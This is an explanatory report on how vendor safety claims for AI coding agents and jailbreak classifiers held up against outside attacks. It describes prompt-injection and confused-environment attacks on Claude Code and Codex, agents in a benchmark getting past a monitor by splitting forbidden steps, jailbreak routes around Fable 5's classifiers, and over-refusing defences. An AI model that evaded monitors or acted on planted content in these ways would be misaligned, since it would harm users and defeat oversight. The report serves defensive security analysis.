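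Crosley also cites a September benchmark, EvasionBench, in which agents got round a monitor without an attacker's help. Each of its 50 tasks required an operation that the monitor forbade. Given three tries, some agents carried out the operation in up to 88 per cent of cases, partly by splitting it across several steps.

In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to shut the attacker's program down, but auto mode blocked the attempt. According to Crosley, this happened because cleaning up after an attack looks a lot like destruction to a classifier.

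Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was "working as designed" and closed his report as "Informative", without treating it as a vulnerability to fix. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". According to Crosley, Anthropic then said that the real protection comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network traffic, but The Next Web attributes that statement to Rehberger. Anthropic's engineers had written much the same in May, so Rehberger and the company probably disagreed little on this point.

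Early in September, Anthropic released versions of Claude Code that narrowed what auto mode approves without asking. For example, Claude Code now asks once before it first reads a file outside the folders it is working in. Crosley points out that it isn't clear from the release notes whether any of this would have stopped Rehberger. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

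### Whether it was prompt injection

Rehberger presented his attack as an indirect prompt injection. Willison (2026) first described it the same way in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, but added a correction on 30 August after a commenter, hyperpape, pointed out that Claude never followed any malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and renamed it a "confused environment attack".

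In a Hacker News thread that Recursing started under the title *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, one commenter compared the attack to a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, but built around Claude's habits. Another argued that the attack had nothing to do with auto mode, because a person approving each command might have let it through, and so might a programmer working without any AI. Rehberger tested only auto mode, so his results don't show whether this is right. Somebody replied that the real problem with auto mode was that it gave people a false sense of security, so they didn't use a sandbox.

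Willison's correction is right under the strict definition of prompt injection. It matters for judging what Anthropic claimed, but it should not reassure users, who lose control of their computers either way. It also exposes a gap in the defence, because a detector that looks for planted instructions can't catch an attack that doesn't use them.

Other researchers did get past auto mode with planted text. *Exploit Brief*, from the AI Now Institute, a sharp critic of AI companies' security claims, describes a test in which Claude Code reviewed the security of an open-source library. The researchers had added a harmful program to the library, along with text that made the program look like a normal part of the review. Claude ran the program. The text read like ordinary documentation and contained no blunt command, but it was still an injection because it led Claude to act against the user's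 interests.

The researchers developed this attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was also one of the three models with no failures in 720 attempts, although Trajectory Labs tested a slightly later release of Claude Code. AI Now Institute gave no attack success rate, saying only that it had repeated the attack "numerous times, with success". These results therefore don't show how often the attack would work, or whether it still works.

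### What the attacks contradict

Wu's claim that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack" was wrong. An attack that works in most attempts and starts from an everyday request is too large an exception for "pretty much" to cover. If Wu meant only prompt injection in the strict sense, Rehberger's attack doesn't count against the claim, but AI Now's does unless Anthropic had strengthened auto mode against it before Wu spoke.

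Rehberger's attack worked, but it wasn't among the 72 scenarios Trajectory Labs tested, so the finding that none of those worked still stands. That finding doesn't extend to attacks in general, because repeating 72 fixed attacks any number of times can't rule out that a different one would work. If Willison's correction is right, Rehberger's attack doesn't refute Cherny's narrower claim about indirect prompt injection, but that claim then covers only some of the ways a web page can take over an agent.

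Wu's other claim, that auto mode carries less risk than the average human reviewer, also holds up. Rehberger didn't test human reviewers, and in a study that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which a person approved the actions, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. These figures are weaker than they look, because users chose their own mode, another model did the grading, and the results reflect blunders more than attacks. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed entirely, and for those users auto mode is very likely an improvement.

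The attacks also confirm what Anthropic's engineers wrote in May, that auto mode was no substitute for a sandbox. Some of the company's staff described auto mode as though it had nearly eliminated a class of attacks, but others correctly described it as a way to lower the attacks' success rate.

Crosley thinks Anthropic's answer to Rehberger was honest, but that the company should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Rehberger was harsher and called the two positions mixed messages. His criticism seems fair for ordinary users, because many of them got auto mode without choosing it and the announcement explaining the change put "does not eliminate risk" near the end of a long post.

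### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

Codex has a similar feature called auto-review. In documentation that AI Now quotes, OpenAI said the feature evaluates requests "that would otherwise pause for a human" and would "improve the default operating point for long-running agentic work". That is a much weaker claim than Wu's. The attack AI Now had built for Claude also worked unchanged against Codex running GPT-5.5 with auto-review on.

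The security company PromptArmor reported a second failure in *agentic auto review approves malware*. An outsider hides an instruction in a bug report on a public project. Codex reads the report and requests extra permissions to install a malicious package, and the automatic approver grants them. The package runs outside Codex's sandbox with all the user's privileges. In May, Anthropic had described the same weakness in Claude Code. A process outside the sandbox determines which commands have to stay inside, and a persuasive injection can get it to make an exception.

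These failures show that auto-review can approve something a careful person would reject, but OpenAI hadn't promised otherwise. According to AI Now, OpenAI advertised auto-review as safer than giving Codex full access, and the results from Trajectory Labs support that. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent of the time with auto-review. Anthropic, which paid for the test, competes with OpenAI and had no obvious reason to make auto-review look good.

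AI Now's researchers told both companies about their attack, though it fell outside the companies' disclosure policies. They concluded that nobody should let an agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted material. Their test supports this for agents that have full use of somebody's computer. It supports this less strongly for agents in a well-built sandbox, because the researchers didn't try to break out of one and relied on other people's reports of sandbox flaws.

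Their brief also contains some evidence that defences have improved. In May 2026 the maintainer of a real software library planted a crude instruction telling AI agents to delete data. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

### When a fixed rule fails

Anthropic has also relied on fixed rules, and outsiders have found gaps in them. Ayush Paul found a way around the limits on Claude's web tool, and Anthropic closed the gap. Willison, who had admired the original design, reported that Anthropic did not pay Paul a bounty because it said it had already found the problem itself.

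The second case involved Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic allowed it to contact only approved network addresses, including one for an Anthropic service that Cowork needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file among the user's documents could make Claude upload other documents to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic wrote afterwards, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Its engineers had thought of the approved addresses as safe destinations and overlooked what somebody could do at one of them. They added a check that rejects any request made with credentials that aren't the user's.

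In both cases the software enforced the rule as written, but the rule allowed something it shouldn't have. Anthropic could identify the gap and close that route permanently. It couldn't do the same with Rehberger's attack, because a classifier has no single faulty line to correct. After Apollo's first attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Similar work might help the classifier catch more attacks like Rehberger's, but it would still miss some.

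| Claim | Scope | Tester | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" | Claude Code in auto mode | Rehberger, August 2026 | Attacker's program ran in 10 of 15 attempts on Opus 5 | "Working as designed"; closed the report as "Informative" |
| Anthropic, August 2026: no successful injection in 720 attempts | 72 fixed scenarios, tuned on an older model, with a generic browser connection | Trajectory Labs, paid by Anthropic | Zero successes for each of three models; Rehberger's later attack was not in the set | Stated when it published the result that auto mode does not eliminate risk |
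| Anthropic, March 2026: less risk than skipping all permissions | Claude Code in auto mode | AI Now Institute, 2026 | Planted text led Claude to run a harmful program; no rate given; the claim still stands | Attack fell outside its disclosure policy |
| OpenAI, 2026: auto-review evaluates requests that would otherwise wait for a human | Codex with auto-review | AI Now Institute and PromptArmor | Harmful programs ran in both tests; no rates given; the claim still stands | AI Now's attack fell outside its disclosure policy |
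| Anthropic: Claude cannot leak private data through the web addresses it visits | Claude's tool for opening web pages | Ayush Paul, July 2026 | Extracted a user's name, home city and employer | Removed the exception; said it already knew of the flaw |
| Anthropic: the agent can contact only approved addresses | Claude Cowork | An outside researcher | Documents went to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service | Added a check on credentials |

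## How have claims about jailbreak-resistant models held up?

Classifiers like the one in auto mode matter even more against jailbreaks, because containment does little when the harm comes from the model's answer. The developer has to get the model to refuse or have a guardrail block the answer. In June 2026, Anthropic's two newest models went offline three days after their release because of a dispute over how well the company's guardrails blocked harmful answers.

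The problem was well known by then. In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* had described attacks that work for many requests and carry over from one model to another. Three years later, on his blog's archive page *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack. He thought the company's work on classifiers was the place to look.

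### Constitutional Classifiers

A model trained to refuse must decide whether to do so while processing the text a user wrote to get round the refusal, and small differences in that text can matter a great deal. In a study of how models confuse one speaker with another, Ye and colleagues reworded their attacks in a different style but kept the meaning, and the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

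Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, add separate models that monitor the conversation. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content it permits and restricts. It uses the list to generate artificial examples of both, adds variations and a pool of harmless text, and trains the classifiers on the result. If a new threat appears, it can change the list and train again. One classifier checks the main model's answer token by token and can stop it before it is complete. Disguising a request therefore helps less, because the answer the user needs must still contain the forbidden information. The work focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

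Anthropic's paper had the subtitle *Defending against Universal Jailbreaks across Thousands of Hours of Red Teaming*, and the testing included a two-month exercise in which participants tried to break the system. The subtitle sounds confident, but it covers only universal jailbreaks, so a narrow jailbreak wouldn't contradict it.

Outsiders did find ways past the classifiers. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked them in cooperation with Anthropic. Xander Davies, a member of the team, said in the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks* that they had found and reported a number of attacks and helped to fix them. Anthropic published more on the classifiers in January 2026, and the ones it released with Claude Fable 5 that June extended the work to more subjects.

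### Ten minutes and seven hours

Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks, which he describes as recipes that reliably produce harmful and accurate information over many exchanges. Getting a model to say one offensive thing doesn't count. After two years of working with most of the leading companies, the team had jailbroken every model it had tested.

But breaking models had become much slower. The team broke one model in about ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, for another released six months later. Davies said he would have been very happy to hear a forecast of that slowdown six months earlier.

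He also rightly called time a rough measure. The comparison covers only two models, and the team broke the earlier one with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes mostly reflect that nobody had blocked that attack. The later model took specialists seven hours, and most people would need longer or never succeed. But only the first person to find a universal jailbreak needs those seven hours. Anyone who gets hold of it afterwards can use it immediately, until the developer notices.

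The time needed to break a model also varies widely around these averages. One model took about five hours to break with requests for help with biological weapons but about ten minutes with other kinds of harmful request, because the developer had concentrated its effort on biology. Among the latest models from different companies, some took half an hour to break and others took five hours. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, attackers can remove the guardrails, and Davies had seen much less progress on preventing this. A company's report that its model is very robust and a Twitter user's report of breaking it on the same day can therefore both be true.

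Davies recalled that when he started, people thought slightly smarter models might understand situations well enough that nobody could talk them into giving harmful answers. This would have been convenient, since companies were making models smarter anyway. His team tested the idea in a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan AI and found that more capable models tended to be only slightly more resistant. The large gains came from companies that had deliberately put money and staff into classifiers and extra training.

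He expected attackers to keep improving too, and warned that "we're a long way from cracking" the problem. He gave the talk soon after his team tested OpenAI's GPT-5, so its figures predate Fable 5 and are not direct evidence about it.

### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the general public. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept the public from using those abilities.

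When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, or about most biology and chemistry, they redirected it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Anthropic had set the classifiers to be cautious and expected complaints. It reported that they redirected requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes requests the classifiers were right to redirect, so it isn't a rate of false alarms.

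Anthropic's evidence came from several kinds of test. Outsiders seeking a cash reward spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Professional testers found none on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. This last test was static, so it shows that Anthropic had dealt with the known techniques but provides very little evidence about new ones. The 1,000 hours of attacks are better evidence because reward hunters can adapt. Compared with the seven hours that Davies's team had once needed, they suggest a real improvement, although reward hunters are not necessarily as good as his team.

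At launch, Anthropic disclosed that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first period of testing. The company also wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was likely impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could detect attackers before they used one on a large scale. To help with detection, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

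So Anthropic had promised a lower success rate and quick detection. It had not promised a model that nobody could jailbreak.

### Reports of a bypass

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in late June, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), that somebody had got past Fable 5's guardrails, which he said were there "to ensure that it can't be used to create cyberattacks". His post is a few lines long and gives no evidence, but readers identified the attacker as Pliny, who had also quickly beaten OpenAI's instruction hierarchy in 2024.

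One of those readers, Matthias Urlichs, doubted that it meant much. He wrote that Pliny had jailbroken almost every model and seemed to have needed many tricks and experience that nobody else has. This offers some reassurance, but less if the method spreads.

Schneier's headline is accurate if any bypass counts as a jailbreak. But Anthropic had said that narrow bypasses would happen, so one narrow bypass doesn't disprove its claim. Disproving it would require evidence that a single technique opened up a wide range of cyberattack abilities, or that narrow jailbreaks were giving attackers serious help. At the end of June, Anthropic maintained that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

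### The order of 12 June

A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, had much greater consequences. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the company took the report to administration officials on Thursday 11 June as a national security matter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

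At 5.21 pm the next day Anthropic received a letter containing an export-control directive. A US official told Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The directive barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everybody. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to do so. Willison had a script checking once a minute whether Fable 5 still answered, and the model stopped answering at 9.59 pm.

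The government's brief public explanation cited national security. The concern was that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use capabilities the guardrails were meant to block. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), anonymous officials claimed that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity and hadn't taken the matter seriously. One complained that the company had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken. Anthropic's side disputed this account. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

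The worry was reasonable. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as exceptionally good at attacking software, and had said that the safeguards on the public version would probably fail one day. When another company's researchers got past part of those safeguards within three days, an official without much technical background could easily think that the safeguards had failed. Whether that was true depended on what the researchers had obtained.

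### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Anthropic sent the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her assessment. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her. By her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers asked for repairs instead. They then turned its output by hand, in several stages, into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

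Moussouris did not think this was a jailbreak, because people who defend software need a model to find a bug, fix it, explain why the fix matters and test it. She told The Atlantic that Fable 5 had been "working as intended", and argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. She and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. CyberScoop counted dozens of cybersecurity experts among the signatories, and quoted Senator Mark Warner asking whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had played a part.

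Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported fuller tests in which several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

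Unlike Moussouris, Anthropic accepted that its classifier had let through something it was meant to block, and it explained this with what it calls a safety margin. The classifier can't perfectly tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic sets it to block many that are probably harmless. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before. Somebody who gets slightly past the classifier therefore usually gets the model to do only harmless work. A more serious jailbreak gets past the margin to something dangerous, but Anthropic judged that Amazon's technique stayed within the margin.

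A safety margin is a sensible design, but it makes successful jailbreaks harder to assess. Anthropic tells the public that the classifier blocks a type of request, and when somebody gets such a request through, it explains that the request was harmless anyway. Both statements can be true, but outsiders can't easily check the second because they don't know where Anthropic thinks the danger begins.

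The comparison with weaker models shows what Amazon's researchers got, but it is less informative about what someone else might get with the same approach. Weaker models could find the flaws in the report and write the one exploit, so these cases couldn't reveal any ability that only Fable 5 has. A better test would have used the technique on difficult code, where only a model as strong as Mythos 5 could succeed. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the results it published in support came from the easy cases. Still, the government had taken a commercial product away from a very large number of people, and the burden was on it to show that the finding was dangerous. Its letter gave no details, and Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence.

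### The return

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026) put the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

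Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked that specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. It also reported that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

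The new classifier blocks one technique, and the 99 per cent figure applies only to that technique. Even there the benefit is unclear, because Fable 5 hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. A user who repeated Amazon's experiment would probably still find the flaws. The classifier could do some good on harder code, where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8, but there it would also hinder defenders who have hard bugs to fix.

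Moussouris kept criticising the guardrails after the models returned. She called them "trigger-happy", and argued that the bugs remain in the software whether or not a model will help find them, while foreign adversaries keep looking. Her argument is strongest for routine repairs and weaker for the most advanced attack skills, which a model could give to a criminal as easily as to a defender. Anthropic had a separate arrangement for those skills, in which vetted organisations used Mythos 5. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company adjusted the safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

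### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published a proposal that uses four criteria and gives more serious jailbreaks higher scores.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
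| Breadth | It works for a few narrow targets | The same technique works for many offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right. It would probably score low on ease of weaponization too, since the researchers had to do several stages of work by hand. Breadth is harder to judge from the published accounts, because almost any code can need repairs but the researchers showed only a couple of offensive uses. The discoverability score would have changed within a week, because few people outside Amazon knew of the technique on 11 June, and by 16 June anybody could read about it in The Atlantic.

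The capability score can also change while the jailbreak stays the same, because it depends on what other models can do. This makes sense as a measure of harm, since an attacker gains nothing from jailbreaking Fable 5 to get help that a free model would give. But each new release then makes jailbreaks of the next company's model look less severe. If several companies release equally dangerous models with equally weak guardrails, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low because it adds little to what attackers already have.

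Anthropic presented the scale as work in progress and hadn't yet explained how to combine the four scores or who would assign them. It said it would start putting preliminary defences in place against the worst jailbreaks, such as one that somebody was already using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and invited researchers to submit jailbreaks through the bug-reporting service HackerOne.

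A shared scale might have slowed things down in June, because officials would have had to say what capability they thought Amazon had unlocked. It wouldn't have settled the argument by itself, because the two sides disagreed about that capability and would have needed someone they both trusted to run the tests.

### Who misjudged the difficulty

Anthropic correctly predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks. It also expected universal ones to be difficult to find, and at the end of June, after thousands of hours of testing, nobody was known to have found one. But three weeks is a short trial, and the models were offline for most of it, so the forecast could still prove too optimistic. The company plainly misjudged how officials would react to a bypass it considered trivial. It had publicly warned that jailbreaks were inevitable, but the warning evidently hadn't prepared the government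 for the first one.

It's harder to say what officials believed. If they thought a competent company could release a model that nobody can jailbreak, they badly underestimated the problem. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry, and Davies's results support this, since his team had broken every model it tested. But the official who complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen seems to have understood the difficulty and to have objected to the company taking the risk. Somebody can reasonably accept that no guardrail is perfect and conclude that a model this good at hacking shouldn't be on general sale.

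But the way the dispute ended doesn't fit that position. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique and promised closer cooperation, including earlier access for government testers. Fable 5 was as capable as before, and Anthropic still said that perfect resistance was probably impossible. Anyone who had objected to the risk of jailbreaks in general had almost as much reason to object on 1 July as on 12 June. During the dispute, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that resolving it might simply take a change of attitude, so that everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy". If so, much of the quarrel was about whether officials trusted the company, and the order is poor evidence of how hard they thought jailbreaks were to prevent.

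Amazon's part is unclear for a different reason. Its researchers found a real gap in what the classifier blocked, but Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) noted that cybersecurity experts later disputed the company's alarm. They questioned how much harm the gap could do, not how hard it would be to close.

Schneier judged Fable 5 against a guarantee that Anthropic had never given. Someone who read only his post would conclude that the safeguards had failed completely, but might conclude that they couldn't fail after hearing only about the 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had corrected both mistakes on launch day, when it reported that the UK institute was already making progress.

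## Why do defences pass their own tests and fail against outsiders?

The test in which Fable 5 resisted 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques was static. Static tests are popular because they are easy to run and repeat. The tester gathers attacks that worked on earlier systems, runs them against the new defence and counts the successes. An adaptive attacker instead starts by studying the defence.

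A static test measures how well a defence resists known attacks. An attack is usually included because it once worked, and developers can train against it as soon as it is public. Suppose Dana's vendor collects a thousand newsletters that fooled last year's assistants and shows that this year's assistant ignores them all. This result is useful because lazy attackers copy old newsletters. But the test doesn't include an attacker like the garden centre, which can open its own account with the vendor, watch what the assistant ignores, and keep rewriting its newsletter until something works.

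*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "adaptive" is ambiguous. Machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works, and security specialists use it for one who keeps trying and learns from each failure. A vendor that reports surviving "adaptive" attacks may have tested against only one of these, but a determined outsider may well be both.

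### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past all 12, with success rates above 90 per cent for most.

There were four types of defence. Some add wording to the prompt, for example by marking off sections of text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks. A third group uses a separate detector to screen inputs or outputs. The last type depends on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't have been the reason,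 so MELON treats the action as the result of an injection.

Each of the team's automated attackers proposed an attack, scored the defended system's reaction and used the score to propose a better one. Against most of the prompt injection defences, the attacker had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks on which GPT-4o mini had shown some improvement in 2024.

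| Type | Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended model | 30% | 100% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Training | StruQ | Close to 0 in its original test | Succeeded in every case tried |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2% in its original test | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Detector | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
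| Detector | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Detector | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Almost none missed in its original test | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

These figures are for defences added to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel. The other two of the twelve, Circuit Breakers and RPO, are defences against jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers and up to 98 per cent against RPO.

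Some of the static figures in the table aren't close to zero. Spotlighting cut the static rate on Gemini only from 30 to 28 per cent. On another model the rate with Spotlighting was 1 per cent, but developers had already trained that model to resist injections, and the rate without Spotlighting was 5 per cent. None of the static attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini even with no added defence, so any defence added to it would also have looked perfect. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75 per cent of scenarios.

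The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in 40 challenges and between them beat all 40. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one person succeeded in each. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent, so much of the humans' advantage came from having many different people try.

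Most individual attempts failed, though. Contestants succeeded in 0.2 per cent of attempts against one GPT-5 Mini agent protected by Prompt Sandwiching, and 0.4 per cent against one Gemini agent protected by MELON. A vendor could truthfully have advertised a block rate above 99 per cent for either agent. Some defended agents did worse than undefended ones. Contestants beat one Gemini model in 9.3 per cent of attempts without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it. A detector that only blocks can hardly make an attack easier, so the gap probably reflects who tried which challenge and how much they had already learned. Success rates per attempt in an open contest are therefore a poor way to compare defences.

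The automated results have limits too. The search had access to a detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often doesn't. The team also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Even so, successful searches were usually short. The median was 13 tries against undefended Gemini and 46 against PIGuard, the most resistant defence in the table. PIGuard also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

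Nasr and colleagues also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. They expected their attacks to fail against these designs in most scenarios, because text that arrives later can't change the plan. These designs suit only some tasks, since an assistant that has to do whatever Tom's email asks can't plan everything before reading it. The study therefore provides strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or detectors to stop a determined attacker, but little evidence about containment.

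### A test with one target

Five months earlier, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) had examined how such good scores came about. StruQ and its successor SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. SecAlign had done so well that the paper introducing it, *SecAlign* (2024), took the results as a hint that "LLMs secure against prompt injections may be possible".

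The tests of both defences had relied mainly on one planted instruction, which told the model to print a particular phrase. A model that refuses this instruction may still obey other planted ones. Jia and colleagues therefore tried many pairs of tasks, such as asking the model to summarise a text that contained a planted request to detect spam. They scored how well the model carried out the planted task, from 0 to 1.

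On the first of two benchmarks, attacks written by hand scored 0.52 against the undefended model but only 0.03 against StruQ and 0.06 against SecAlign, so both defences gave real protection against them. An existing method that optimises the attack's wording by computer had scored 0.04 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign in the original tests. With varied tasks it scored 0.80 and 0.24, and a version adapted to the two defences scored 1.00 and 0.46. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the team ran it on only 50 pairs of tasks from this benchmark, so the figures are more a warning about the original tests than an estimate of risk in a product.

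The original tests also failed to show that the defences made the models less useful. To show that their models were still useful, the developers had compared them with an older and quite different model. On ordinary tasks with right answers, the undefended model scored 0.65, StruQ 0.54 and SecAlign 0.48.

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy. The model stayed useful, but the handwritten attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks. These scores may be high partly because the benchmarks join the instruction and the data into a single prompt. If that prompt went in as a user's message, the planted task had the user's authority, and the hierarchy gave the model no reason to ignore it. Developers often build products that way, as Rehberger had noticed, so the result still matters to them. But it's weaker evidence about text that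 arrives through a tool, which the hierarchy ranks lowest.

For detectors, the problem was often the choice of measure. Researchers tend to report how reliably a detector ranks attacks as more suspicious than clean text, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a detector in a product also needs a threshold for flagging text, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good threshold. Meta's PromptGuard scored 0.92 for ranking, but at the threshold it used, it flagged 89 per cent of clean samples as attacks. Attention Tracker had a perfect ranking score on the harder benchmark but missed 69 per cent of the attacks.

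### What a defence learns from its examples

Training on known attacks is meant to teach a model what an attack is, but it can also teach the model whatever else the examples have in common. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this by giving models two harmless exam questions in a row. One version of Meta's Llama 3, trained with the StruQ defence, refused 6 per cent of the first questions and 90 per cent of the second. Before that training, it had refused 4 per cent of the second questions. The attacks in StruQ's training data tend to come late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to treat whatever comes late as an attack.

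Single words had a similar effect. Adding a word that is common in attacks but harmless in context raised refusals by up to 50 per cent, while adding a random technical term did not. A model that relies on such cues will do well on a static test whose attacks share the layout and vocabulary of its training examples. Li and colleagues measured false alarms here, not missed attacks, but the same reliance would explain why an attack that looks like ordinary office text gets through.

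To strengthen defences, developers now train models on thousands of automatically generated attacks, but He et al. found in November 2026 that a larger collection may contain little that is new. They ran two published attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attack methods. The highest attack success rate was 47.5 per cent against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5 per cent against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

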